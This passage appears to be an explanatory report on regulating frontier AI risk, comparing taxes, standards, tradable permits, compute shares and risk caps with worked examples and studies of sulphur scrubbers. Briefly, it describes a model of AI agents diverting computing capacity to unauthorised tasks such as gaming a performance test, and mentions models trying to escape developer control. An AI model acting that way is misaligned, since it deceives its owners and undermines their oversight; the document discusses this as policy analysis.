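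Sometimes the harm depends mostly on the least safe developer. Somebody looking for help with a weapon can try one model after another until one answers, and a thief who wants a powerful model's weights can go to the company with the weakest security. In the three-developer example, developer 3 removes only three of its 20 units of risk under the tax, compared with seven under the uniform standard, so the worst model is more dangerous under the tax.

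For developer 3 to remove seven units, the tax would have to rise to $28 million per unit. Developer 1 would then remove all 20 of its units and developer 2 would remove 14, although their extra removals would not make the least safe model any safer. The total cost would be $494 million, nearly three times the cost of the uniform standard. Equal marginal costs therefore do not indicate the cheapest outcome when only the least safe model matters.

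Most risks from frontier models probably lie in between. An accident with one company's AI agent is likely to add to the total harm whatever other companies do, while a weapons filter does little good if a comparable model has none. An evaluator could therefore assess each danger separately. A minimum standard would suit theft and deliberate misuse better than a tradable standard, and a charge could still work for accidents.

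The least safe developer may also be outside the scheme. A tax in one country may push training to another, and Bornstein and Bedi propose free permits partly to keep companies from moving. Weil concedes that liability has the same problem unless countries enforce each other's judgments, which he thinks may not be feasible between the United States and China. He adds that a company can raise the risk from its rivals. If it publishes an open model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, and an American competitor rushes out a dangerous product in response, no court would hold the first company liable. A tax on that company's own hazard would not charge it for this added risk either.

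### Rules that fall on the wrong firms

A charge or standard can also go wrong because of who has to comply. Companies often build products for medicine, law or finance on a general model that another company made. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model the maker of a general model and one company that adapts it for a specialised use, with the two sharing the revenue. The maker first raises safety to some level, and then the second company raises it further.

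In the simplest case, the product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the maker and the specialist share the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator makes the specialist alone responsible for reaching 0.49. The maker can then add nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the rule. The specialist spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245, so it barely makes a profit, while the maker earns 0.245 at no cost. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

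Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist has this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as both get some of it. Standards on both companies can work much better. If the maker must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. Both would have gained from agreeing to these levels without a rule, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement.

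A tax on the specialist doesn't backfire in this simple case. Suppose the specialist pays 0.1 for each unit by which safety falls short of 1. It then adds 0.3 whatever the maker does, so the maker gains nothing by cutting its own share and still adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.55. The minimum standard backfired because it required the specialist to make up whatever the maker left undone, which a constant charge per unit doesn't do.

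A tax can still fall on the wrong sector. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity to tasks the owners didn't authorise, such as gaming a performance test. More diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. In the version with two sectors, such as software and consumer devices, the government charges for AI capacity and returns the money to households. The table shows the effect of raising the charge slightly from zero, as rates of change per unit of charge.

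| | Charge on software only | Charge on devices only | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity in software | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| AI capacity in devices | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Human welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

A charge on the device sector makes matters worse by changing prices. With less AI capacity, the sector produces less, so software becomes relatively plentiful and cheap. Useful work in software then pays less, and the software agents divert more of their capacity. A uniform charge still raises welfare here, but by less than a charge on software alone. Pinter chose the numbers for illustration and says that real rates for each sector would need careful calibration. A small uniform charge also raised welfare in all 27 combinations of the agents' incentives that he tried, so a regulator who can't tell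 the sectors apart might still do better with a uniform charge than with none.

Pinter also lets owners pay for checks that make diversion less rewarding. If all firms check more without changing their AI capacity, welfare may not rise, because useful output and wages go up and the agents have less reason to do useful work. But moving a little spending from capacity to checks raises welfare. This supports a charge on capacity but not on spending on checks, although officials would again have to distinguish between the two.

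Even a regulator who could measure diversion would need to know where it happened. When Pinter assumed that diversion in software was a tenth as dangerous as diversion in devices, a small expansion of AI capacity in devices lowered total diversion but raised the probability of a loss. Welfare still rose, because the extra production was worth more than the extra risk.

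## Choosing between a fixed price and a fixed quantity when costs are uncertain

In the three-developer example, the regulator knew every cost curve, so a tax of $12 million per unit and a cap of 39 permits led to the same result. If every safety measure turns out to cost a third more than the regulator expected, the developers stop sooner under the tax and remove 15.75 units of risk instead of 21. Under the cap, they still remove 21 units, but the permit price rises to $16 million. A regulator that is unsure about costs therefore has to choose whether to fix the marginal cost of safety with a tax and let the amount of safety vary, or fix the amount with a cap and let the marginal cost vary.

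### Weitzman's formula

The economist Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which mistake costs less. His regulator names either a price or a quantity and has to live with it until the next revision. The firm then finds out its true costs and responds. Weitzman defined Δ as the expected net benefit under the best price minus the expected net benefit under the best quantity, so a positive Δ favours the price. When the cost and benefit curves are roughly quadratic near the target,

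Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ² | Variance of marginal cost, which is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of it |
| C″ | Slope of the marginal cost curve: how much more each unit of safety costs than the one before (positive) |
| B″ | Slope of the marginal benefit curve: how much less each unit is worth than the one before (zero or negative) |

The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″, so a price is better than a quantity if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and worse if it rises more slowly.

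Suppose an industry's marginal cost of safety, in millions of dollars, is equally likely to be 2q + 4 or 2q − 4, where q is the number of units of risk it removes. The slope of marginal cost, C″, is then 2, and its variance, σ², is 16. The tenth unit is worth $20 million, which is also its expected cost, so the regulator can either set a tax of $20 million per unit or require 10 units. Under the tax, the industry removes 8 units if costs are high and 12 if they are low.

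This flexibility saves σ²/(2C″), or $4 million on average, because the industry does more when safety is cheap and less when it is expensive. But varying the amount of safety also lowers the average benefit by half the steepness of marginal benefit times the variance of q (4 in this example). If B″ is −1, that loss is $2 million, so Δ is +2 and the tax is better. If B″ is −5, the loss is $10 million, so Δ is −6 and the requirement is better.

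If every unit of safety is worth about the same, the regulator can set that value as the price, which leads firms to choose the right amount. But if falling short does far more harm than overshooting does good, the regulator should fix the amount. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply a share would waste money because their costs differ, but offering a price per flight might attract too few flights.

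Flat marginal costs also make a tax risky, because a small error in the price moves the quantity a long way. With B″ at −1, lowering C″ from 2 to 0.5 reduces Δ from +2 to −16. When marginal costs are very steep, the choice matters little, because firms do about the same amount under either instrument. Weitzman pointed out that a price can be a disastrous choice if either marginal benefits are steep or marginal costs are flat, whereas a quantity is a very bad choice only in a narrow set of conditions. He suspected that planners who don't know the slopes would often prefer quantities for that reason.

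The formula does not include the regulator's uncertainty about benefits. Developers respond to their own costs, so an error about benefits does the same damage under a fixed price as under a fixed quantity, unless it is correlated with an error about costs.

### Several developers

Weitzman also covered industries with many producers, whose costs may not all be high at the same time. Suppose three developers each have a marginal cost of 6q + 4 or 6q − 4, independently of one another, and B″ is −5. Their cost variations partly cancel, so the total amount of safety varies less under a tax than it did with one producer. The tax does better than individual fixed quotas by $0.7 million in total, whereas with one producer it did worse by $6 million.

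Tradable permits, which Weitzman did not analyse in that paper, do better than either because they fix the total and still let the developer with the lowest costs do the most work. They do better than the tax by $2 million. Frontier developers rely on similar chips and staff, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which would bring the comparison closer to the case of a single producer.

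Permits have this advantage only if a unit of safety at one developer can replace a unit at another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to goods that are imperfect substitutes, and finds that fixed quantities may then be more efficient than tradable ones. When the goods are complements, tradable quantities are never the best instrument. Different companies' security against theft may be complements, since overall security depends on the least secure company.

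### Which slope fits catastrophic AI risk

The risk of a catastrophe does not by itself favour a cap over a tax. If the disaster would always cause the same loss, equal cuts in its probability are worth the same amount. Lowering the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million is worth $1 million, whether it is the first such cut or the fortieth. B″ is then zero, and the formula favours a tax, here $1 million for each one-in-a-million chance of the disaster. A larger loss would raise the tax, but B″ would still be zero.

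The marginal benefit of safety changes sharply where safety has a threshold. One of Weitzman's examples is a level of defence just sufficient to neutralise an opponent's offence, and protecting model weights is similar. Security that almost stops a determined attacker may be worth little, and security well beyond what would stop the attacker adds little more. Systems meant to contain a model that tries to escape its developer's control may have a similar threshold. A required level of protection suits these dangers better than a tax does.

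If the total risk is large, marginal benefit can rise as safety increases. A catastrophe with a cumulative hazard of H, the sum of the risks over a period, has a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Cutting H by 0.1 lowers that probability by 2.6 percentage points if the probability starts at 75%, but by 8.4 points if it starts at 20%. Avoiding one danger is worth more if another is unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If marginal benefit rises faster than marginal cost, the regulator should require as much safety as possible.

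Even if an evaluator treats each danger separately, the formula's inputs are hard to estimate. The slope of marginal benefit depends on how harm changes with safety measures that no developer has yet tried against a catastrophe.

### When costs and benefits rise together

The basic formula assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit. Weitzman also gave a version that drops this assumption by subtracting σ_ab/C″ from Δ, where σ_ab is the covariance of marginal cost and marginal benefit. In the example where B″ is −1, suppose a unit of safety is worth $2 million more than expected whenever it costs $4 million more, and $2 million less whenever it costs $4 million less. The covariance is 8, so Δ falls from +2 to −2.

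This could easily happen with AI. A model that turns out to be more capable than expected may be both harder to make safe and more dangerous. A tax would lead its developer to do less safety work when that work mattered most.

Kang also considers a regulator who knows the average benefit of a unit but not how benefit relates to cost. Suppose that average is $20 million at every quantity. If benefit and cost are unrelated, the $20 million tax beats the ten-unit requirement by $4 million. If a unit is worth $40 million when costs are high and nothing when they are low, the tax does $36 million worse than the requirement. Kang proves that a fixed quantity gives the best worst-case result for this regulator, even if the regulator can choose any payment schedule. If the regulator knows that safety tends to be worth more when it costs less, a payment per unit equal to the average benefit is best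 instead.

Kang's result depends on judging policies by their worst case, which a regulator with some evidence about the relationship need not do. The regulator should still ask why safety might turn out to be expensive, because trouble in controlling a model is much stronger evidence about how dangerous it is than an unexpected rise in chip prices.

### Rules that the regulator can revise

Weitzman noted that the choice between a tax and a cap would not matter if regulators could adjust either one continually and firms responded at once. The longer a mistaken tax or cap stays in place, the more the choice matters. But revision cannot undo a catastrophe, so it matters whether the regulator learns before or after the technology spreads.

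Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who learns about a technology both by watching its use grow and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, and the developer knows at least as much as the regulator but suffers less from the harms or gains more from success. The policy that does best in the worst case is a speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period. As in their earlier paper, the limit is adjustable and there is no charge below it. If the developer chooses to stay below the cap, it has a reason to wait for more information, and its caution leaves society no worse off than if it had scaled up to the cap.

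The regulator also has no reason to abandon this rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with their strongest worst-case guarantee, only this one has that property. This matters for AI because a government may announce a strict limit and then give in when a company is close to a valuable release.

Permits are more flexible if developers can save them for later or borrow from future allocations. But *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2019) found that, in a simple model where firms learn their future costs before the regulator does, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity is always better than permits that firms can move through time. AI developers could also save up permits and use them all at once, just as their models became most dangerous.

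### Combining a cap with a price ceiling

A regulator can combine price and quantity controls by setting a cap and promising to sell extra permits at a fixed price, which then acts as a ceiling on the permit price. It can add a floor by promising to buy permits back at a lower fixed price. Roberts and Spence were among the first to examine such hybrids, in 1976, according to Kang.

In the example, a cap that required the industry to remove ten units would lead to a permit price of $24 million if costs were high. With a price ceiling of $22 million, the industry would remove nine units and buy one extra permit. If costs were low, the permit price would be $16 million, and a price floor of $18 million would lead the industry to remove 11 units. The table gives the average loss compared with an ideal regulator who knew the true costs.

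| Rule | Units removed if costs are high or low | Loss if B″ = −1, $ million | Loss if B″ = −5, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $20 million | 8 or 12 | 0.67 | 7.14 |
| Cap requiring 10 units | 10 or 10 | 2.67 | 1.14 |
| Cap with a $22 million ceiling | 9 or 10 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Cap with the ceiling and an $18 million floor | 9 or 11 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The cap with both limits beats the pure tax and the pure cap whichever slope is right, so it is useful to a regulator who doesn't know the slope. A charge that followed the whole marginal benefit curve would remove the loss in this example. Weitzman left such schedules out of his comparison because they are costly to draw up and hard to understand.

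A price ceiling on permits would be dangerous if safety costs more because the models are more dangerous, since the government would then sell extra permits just when the risk is higher. Ceilings are therefore better suited to ordinary accidents, where a somewhat higher total is tolerable, than to risks with a threshold that nobody should cross.

### Options for pacing frontier developers

Proposals to slow the development of AI raise the same choice, although none sets a price. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control, lists four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It suggests starting with the simplest option and choosing only one of the second and third.

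| Option | The group's example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | That nobody trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and whether it publishes |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research | Which models did the work |
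| Risk cap | Less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself |

Requiring companies to publish their safety research partly solves the problem of distinguishing it from research that makes models more capable. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for the computing power and give the results to its rivals. But a company may avoid using its best code in experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would start the safety share at 5% and let auditors approve some redactions.

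The group considers a well-run risk cap the best of the four. Fixed compute shares add most of their extra time early, when models are weaker, while a risk cap slows developers when the danger is greatest and rewards them for choosing a safer design. However, the cap relies on outside assessors' judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are easier to check and apply equally to everyone.

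Even a 1% monthly cap is very loose by the standards of other industries. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### How Gan's model divides a developer's compute

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares these options using a model of the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The developer divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Without regulation, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75%.

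These inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates. The group offered the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example", along with a 40% risk under a good risk cap and about a year for China to catch up if American development stopped. Gan fitted the model to those numbers and added his own assumptions, such as that compute doubles every six months.

The hazard, or chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet, is

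λ = [h(F) + k(F)·v]·e^(−S).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | How capable the best model is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end |
| v | How fast F is rising |
| h(F) | Danger per month of having a model this capable in operation |
| k(F) | Danger from each step towards a stronger model |
| S | Stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers |

Slower development leaves the danger from the steps unchanged and adds months of danger from operating each model. It reduces the total only if the developer uses the time well, mainly by building safety knowledge. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, which is Gan's term for the rate at which research turns into protection. At the value he fitted to the group's numbers, a month of research at the usual 5% share of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Putting all compute into safety makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times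 as fast, because extra compute has diminishing returns.

Gan's regulator promises that total hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would alone be 57 times that limit. At the fitted productivity of safety research, the developer needs to devote all its compute to that research for at least 17.2 months to bring the hazard down to the limit, and it has 30 months in total. If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

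Gan then describes a policy that can let the developer keep both promises. For 12 months, the developer stops capability research and uses all its compute for safety. By the end of that year its compute has quadrupled, so 12.5% of it is enough for the capability research that would have taken 50% a year earlier. The developer then follows its original schedule a year late and can spend the other 87.5% on safety. It keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that lower bound the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

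The loss falls on customers, who receive no service for 30 months. The policy eliminates all service value in the first two years and 13% of it over five years. A regulator who could rule out a productivity below the fitted value could choose a version that loses less service value, with 7.5 months of safety research followed by a more even division of compute.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk at fitted productivity | Service value lost over two years | Over five years |
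|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| The same year, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| Cheapest policy for the fitted productivity | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

The 4.1% and 13% are losses of service value, not risks. They look small partly because compute keeps doubling, so services in later years are worth far more than those in the first two. Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule. A company with no customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that growth, so the real cost of the strictest policy could be much higher.

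Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), examines whether the extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Customers are the cheaper source if their share of compute once development is complete will be above a threshold. Otherwise, some of the extra compute should also come from capability research.

### A fixed hazard or fixed compute shares

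Gan compares his results with Weitzman's, although neither of the rules he contrasts is a tax. A ceiling on monthly hazard fixes the danger at any moment, so the delay can change if safety research proves weak. Minimum compute shares fix the dates instead, and the risk can change. In the table, the compute rule gives 25% to safety and 7.7% to capability research, which delays completion by exactly 12 months. Gan rescaled the hazards for each productivity level so that the risk at full speed is always 75%.

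| Productivity compared with the fitted value | Ceiling: delay | Ceiling: risk | Compute shares: delay | Compute shares: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |
| Zero | Never finishes | – | 12 months | 80% |

The ceiling does badly here because it limits the hazard in each month but not the total. The developer in this simulation proceeds as usual until it reaches the ceiling in month 13, then slows just enough to stay there. With weak safety research it spends years near the limit, and the risks add up. The learn-first policy obeys the same ceiling but leaves a risk of only 2% at the fitted productivity, because it stays far below the limit most of the time. A regulator therefore can't infer much about the total risk from a monthly ceiling without also knowing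 how developers will comply. Gan notes that a cap on cumulative hazard would limit the total directly.

The comparison also depends on whether the models' dangers are rescaled when safety research is less productive. If they stay fixed, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%. The ceiling then lowers the risk to 88.1% but requires 33 months of delay. The ceiling breaks the 12-month deadline whether the dangers are fixed or rescaled.

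Weitzman's comparison of slopes also applies when a safety measure causes delay instead of financial cost. If a rival would overtake the developer after a year, the harm from delay rises sharply at that point, and a rule that fixes the dates can keep the delay shorter than that. If models become uncontrollable beyond some level of hazard, exceeding that level is the worse mistake, and a ceiling on hazard protects against it.

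Slowing down can also increase risk. At zero productivity, the compute shares raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the developer operates each dangerous model for longer and learns nothing. Limiting research to older models raises it by 17 points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by almost five points, because the first model is not very dangerous and the developer later has more compute, which gets it through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

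Gan repeated the comparison for ten versions of the safety technology, each time adjusting each rule so that it used a year of delay. The compute shares lowered risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. Under the ceiling, the change in risk ranged from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. The simulated developer follows a fixed method of compliance, so a company that planned ahead could do better under the ceiling.

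Gan's conclusions about feasibility depend more on some inputs than on others. Forecasters and surveyed AI researchers estimate risks well below 75%, but scaling the hazard and the ceiling down together leaves the productivity requirements unchanged. If half of the safety knowledge stops being useful as models become more capable, the productivity required for the learn-first policy rises from 0.69 to 1.07 times the fitted value. If development at full speed would take 36 months instead of 18, the requirement falls to 0.59 times the fitted value, but customers lose 43% of five-year service value instead of 13%.

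## How each kind of rule changes the techniques developers use

In the examples so far, developers' cost curves were fixed. Over a few years, a rule also gives developers a reason to look for cheaper ways to reduce risk. Economists use the term induced technical change for new or improved techniques that firms adopt because of a rule. The kind of rule affects how much a developer gains from a better technique and which techniques are worth looking for.

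### What a better technique is worth

The three developers from the earlier example each have 20 units of risk, and their cost parameters are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose one of them finds a technique that halves its cost parameter, so that every unit of safety costs half as much. The table shows how much the technique saves that developer, in millions of dollars, if the other two change nothing.

| Rule | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
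|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform standard of seven units | 12.25 | 24.5 | 49 |
| Tax of $12 million per unit | 68 | 36 | 18 |
| Separate standards of 12, 6 and 3 units | 36 | 18 | 9 |

Under the tax, developer 2 saves $18 million on the six units it was already removing. It saves another $18 million by removing six more, because each now costs $9 million on average to remove and would incur $12 million in tax if it stayed. Under the uniform standard, it saves half the cost of removing its seven units and has no reason to remove an eighth.

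Developer 3 gains more from the technique under the uniform standard because the standard moves it much further up its marginal cost curve, to $28 million instead of $12 million.

In the last row of the table, each developer starts at the level it would choose under the tax. From equal starting levels, the tax always rewards a better technique more, because the developer saves on the units it already removed and also profits from removing more. If the cost parameter falls from c to c′, a developer that must remove a fixed t/c units saves ½(c − c′)(t/c)². Under a tax of t it saves ½t²(1/c′ − 1/c), which is c/c′ times as much. A technique that halves the cost parameter therefore earns twice as much under the tax as under the fixed requirement. Developer 1 gets slightly less than double because it runs out of risk to remove.

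If the technique costs $30 million to develop, developers 1 and 2 would pay for it under the tax, but only developer 3 would under the uniform standard, for a net gain of $19 million. But dividing the work as the tax does would save the industry $45.5 million without any new technique, so some of the research the standard encourages is into doing work that another developer could do more cheaply.

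Safety also changes under the tax. If developer 2 adopts the technique, the total removed rises from 21 units to 27, whereas under the standard it stays at 21.

### Falling permit prices

With tradable permits, the total also stays at 21, but the better technique lowers the permit price. When developer 2 halves its costs, the price falls from $12 million to about $9.3 million. If each developer receives 13 free permits, developer 2 saves $26.2 million, compared with $36 million under the tax.

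The reward shrinks further once rivals have cut their costs. If developers 1 and 3 have already halved theirs, the permit price is $7 million before developer 2 does anything, and adopting the technique saves developer 2 only $12.75 million. Developer 2 has gained $11.25 million from the cheaper permits without spending anything on research. A developer that expects others to cut their costs therefore has some reason to wait.

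A developer that has to buy all its permits at auction, by contrast, gains from a lower price. Developer 2 would save about $61 million by improving first, if it took its own effect on the price into account. The regulator can also stop the price from falling by withdrawing permits. Withdrawing six after developer 2's improvement would bring the price back to $12 million, and the gain from the improvement would go into safety.

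### Rules that name the technique

Under a design standard, a developer gains only from making the required measure cheaper. In an earlier example, a developer had to remove 12 units of risk and spent $108 million when it could mix filters with access limits, but $144 million when the rule required filters alone. If it finds a way to halve the cost of access limits and can choose its methods, it shifts some work to them and its total cost falls to $86.4 million. Under the filter rule it saves nothing, so it has no reason to look for the improvement.

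Early support for one technique can also delay a better one. Armitage (2022), in *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studied standards and subsidies for efficient lighting. Support for halogen and compact fluorescent bulbs brought immediate environmental benefits, but it could also draw buyers away from the more efficient LED bulbs that came later, because a household that has just fitted new bulbs has little reason to replace them.

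A safety regulator faces the same choice if only one technique works today and the danger is urgent. It can reduce the cost of requiring that technique by accepting any other measure that passes the same test. But the test must be able to show that the replacement is as safe, so the regulator still has the difficulty of measuring results.

### Success that brings a stricter rule

Developers may hold back from researching cheaper safety techniques if they expect the regulator to respond by requiring more safety, which economists call the ratchet effect. Under the uniform standard, developer 3 spends $98 million, and the better technique would cut that to $49 million. If the regulator then raised the requirement to ten units, developer 3 would spend $100 million, more than it spent originally, even if the research had cost nothing.

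American air pollution law gave firms some reason to fear this. From 1987, federal guidelines told applicants for certain permits to start from the most stringent control technology available, and to rule it out only if they could show it was technically or economically infeasible. A firm that showed a cleaner technique worked could therefore raise the requirement for the next plant. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001) notes that this ratchet effect could discourage new techniques, but does not test whether it did.

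Competition between developers can have the opposite effect. If the regulator raises the requirement to ten units, the costs of developers 1 and 2 roughly double, while developer 3's barely change. Developer 3 might welcome or even lobby for the stricter rule if the higher costs slowed its rivals. An outside company that sells safety tools has an even clearer interest in stricter rules, because they would bring it customers.

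A tax is less exposed to this problem when every unit of safety is worth about the same, because the right tax then depends on the harm and not on the developers' costs. A regulator could leave it at $12 million however cheap safety became. The right permit cap does depend on those costs, and in Surat the regulator lowered the cap when permits proved cheap. A single plant out of 162 could hardly have caused that, but with only a handful of frontier developers, a single developer could cause a similar cut.

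### How a better technique can raise marginal cost

Halving the cost parameter lowers marginal cost at every level of safety, and economists often assume that every improvement in technique does the same. Amir, Germain and Van Steenberghe (2008) proved in *On the Impact of Innovation on the Marginal Abatement Cost Curve* that whether it does depends on the type of technique. In their model, a firm uses capital and a polluting input, energy, and loses profit when a limit makes it emit less than it otherwise would.

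They found that marginal cost falls throughout when the improvement is in "end-of-pipe" equipment, which removes pollution after the firm has created it. The nearest AI equivalent is a filter on a model's answers. But when a firm switches to a cleaner input, such as gas instead of coal, marginal cost falls under loose limits and rises under strict ones. Their formula for it is

marginal cost = a[f₂(k, aê) − q],

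where ê is the emissions limit, a is the amount of energy the firm can use per unit of emissions, k is capital, f₂ is the value of what one more unit of energy produces, and q is the price of energy. A cleaner input raises a, which has two opposite effects. The firm can use more energy within the same limit, so the last unit of energy is worth less and the bracket shrinks. But each unit of emissions now allows more production, so giving up a unit means giving up more output, which is why a also multiplies the bracket.

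Suppose an AI developer earns $20 million on the first unit of use of its model, and a little less on each further unit until the twentieth is worth nothing. At first, each unit of use creates one unit of risk, and the developer can reduce risk only by limiting use. The developer then trains the model so that each unit of use creates half as much risk. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Limit on risk | Total cost, old model | Total cost, new model | Marginal cost, old model | Marginal cost, new model |
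|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 32 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 units | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 units | 128 | 72 | 16 | 24 |

The new model lowers the total cost at each of these limits. But with a limit of four units, the marginal cost rises from $16 million to $24 million, because cutting one more unit of risk now means turning away two units of use. If permits enforced that limit, their price would rise too. An evaluator who assumed that better techniques always lower marginal cost would wrongly forecast a lower price.

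Under a tax of $16 million, safer training would raise this developer's total risk from four units to six, because the developer would serve three times as many users. If the tax equals the harm, this is a good outcome, since the extra use is worth more than the harm it does.

Amir and colleagues also considered improvements with no environmental purpose. If a firm gets more output from the same capital and energy, its marginal cost of cutting emissions rises, unless capital is a strong substitute for energy. In the AI example, if a more capable model doubled the earnings from each unit of use, the marginal cost of limiting use would also double. More capable models can therefore make it more expensive to restrict use, even as better filters make filtering cheaper.

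Even with equipment that cleans up after production, a cheaper technology can lower the marginal cost of some reductions and raise that of others. Amir and colleagues quote an example from Baker and colleagues about scrubbers. Dry scrubbers remove 80–90% of the sulphur dioxide, while wet ones are more expensive and remove more than 95%. If dry scrubbers become cheaper, the marginal cost falls for the reductions they can achieve and rises for the further reductions that need wet ones. The same would happen with a basic filter that stopped 85% of harmful requests for $10 million and a thorough one that stopped 96% for $30 million. Going from 85% to 96% would cost about $1.8 million per percentage point. If the basic filter's cost fell to $4 million, each of those points would cost about $2.4 million, although no level of protection would have become more expensive in total.

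A fall in marginal cost doesn't prove that a technique is cleaner either. Murty and Nagpal (2023) showed in *On the impact of technological change on plant-level and sectoral marginal abatement* that a technique that pollutes more can lower marginal cost. They also estimated that the marginal cost of cutting carbon dioxide in India's coal power sector rose by 14.5% between 2010 and 2015. About half of the rise came from technical change, mostly because plants emitted more from a given amount of coal, and the rest came from changes in the plants' capacity and management.

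### Evidence from sulphur scrubbers

American rules on sulphur dioxide changed from a required removal rate to tradable permits, so Popp could compare inventions under both. A 1977 law required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas, and set the rate at 70% for plants whose emissions were already low. The 1990 Clean Air Act repealed the 90% rule and set up the permit market, where trading began in 1995.

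Popp had data on 180 scrubbers that started operating between 1973 and 1997. The table sorts them by removal rate.

| Rule for new plants | Below 90% | Exactly 90% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal standard (construction began before August 1971) | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Emission limits under the 1970 law | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| 90% removal under the 1977 law | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| 1990 law (started operating from 1990) | 1 | 3 | 22 |

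Under the 90% rule, plants most often chose to meet the requirement exactly. After 1990, 19 of the 26 new scrubbers removed at least 95%.

Popp counted American patents on sulphur dioxide control since 1900 to find out whether inventions explained the change. He used them to calculate a stock of knowledge for each year, giving each patent its greatest weight four years after it was granted. He then tested whether a larger stock was associated with better or cheaper scrubbers, controlling for the rules each plant faced and the price of low-sulphur coal.

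The average patent from before 1990 had almost no effect on removal rates. The average patent from the 1990s raised them by 0.024 percentage points after four years, and a typical year's patents together raised them by about 1.6 points. The older patents still had almost no effect when Popp assumed they took 17 years to reach full influence, so slow adoption does not seem to explain the difference.

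Both sets of patents lowered costs. Four years after its grant, an average patent from before 1990 cut about $4,100 a year from the average $3.05 million cost of running a plant's scrubber, and one from the 1990s cut about $6,400. The removal standard therefore encouraged invention, but only of the kind that made scrubbers with 90% removal cheaper. Under the permit market, a plant could sell the permits it saved by removing more, so improving removal was profitable too.

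The permit market did not produce more inventions. Patents averaged 71 a year in the 1980s and 66 in the mid-1990s, and they peaked before trading began. Popp attributes this partly to low permit prices. Forecasters had expected $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase, but the price fell to around $100. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship, so many plants could comply by changing fuel. Technical change accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in marginal cost between 1985 and 1995, according to a study Popp cites.

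The comparison covers just 26 scrubbers from the 1990s, and the plants that chose a scrubber when they could have switched to lower-sulfur coal may have been those with the most to gain from a good one. The permit price was also not the only incentive, because the 1990 law gave extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90% of the sulfur dioxide.

Neither instrument solves the problem that research can be worth far more to an industry than to the firm that pays for it. Popp estimated that an average patent from before 1990 was worth about $35,000 to one plant over a scrubber's lifetime and about $6 million to the industry's 174 plants together, while the research behind a typical American patent cost about $1.5 million. No single plant would have paid for that research, though a company that sold scrubbers to all of them might have. AI developers may likewise underinvest in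 safety techniques that rivals can copy, even if a tax or permit scheme rewards them fully for their own savings.

### Evidence from leaded petrol

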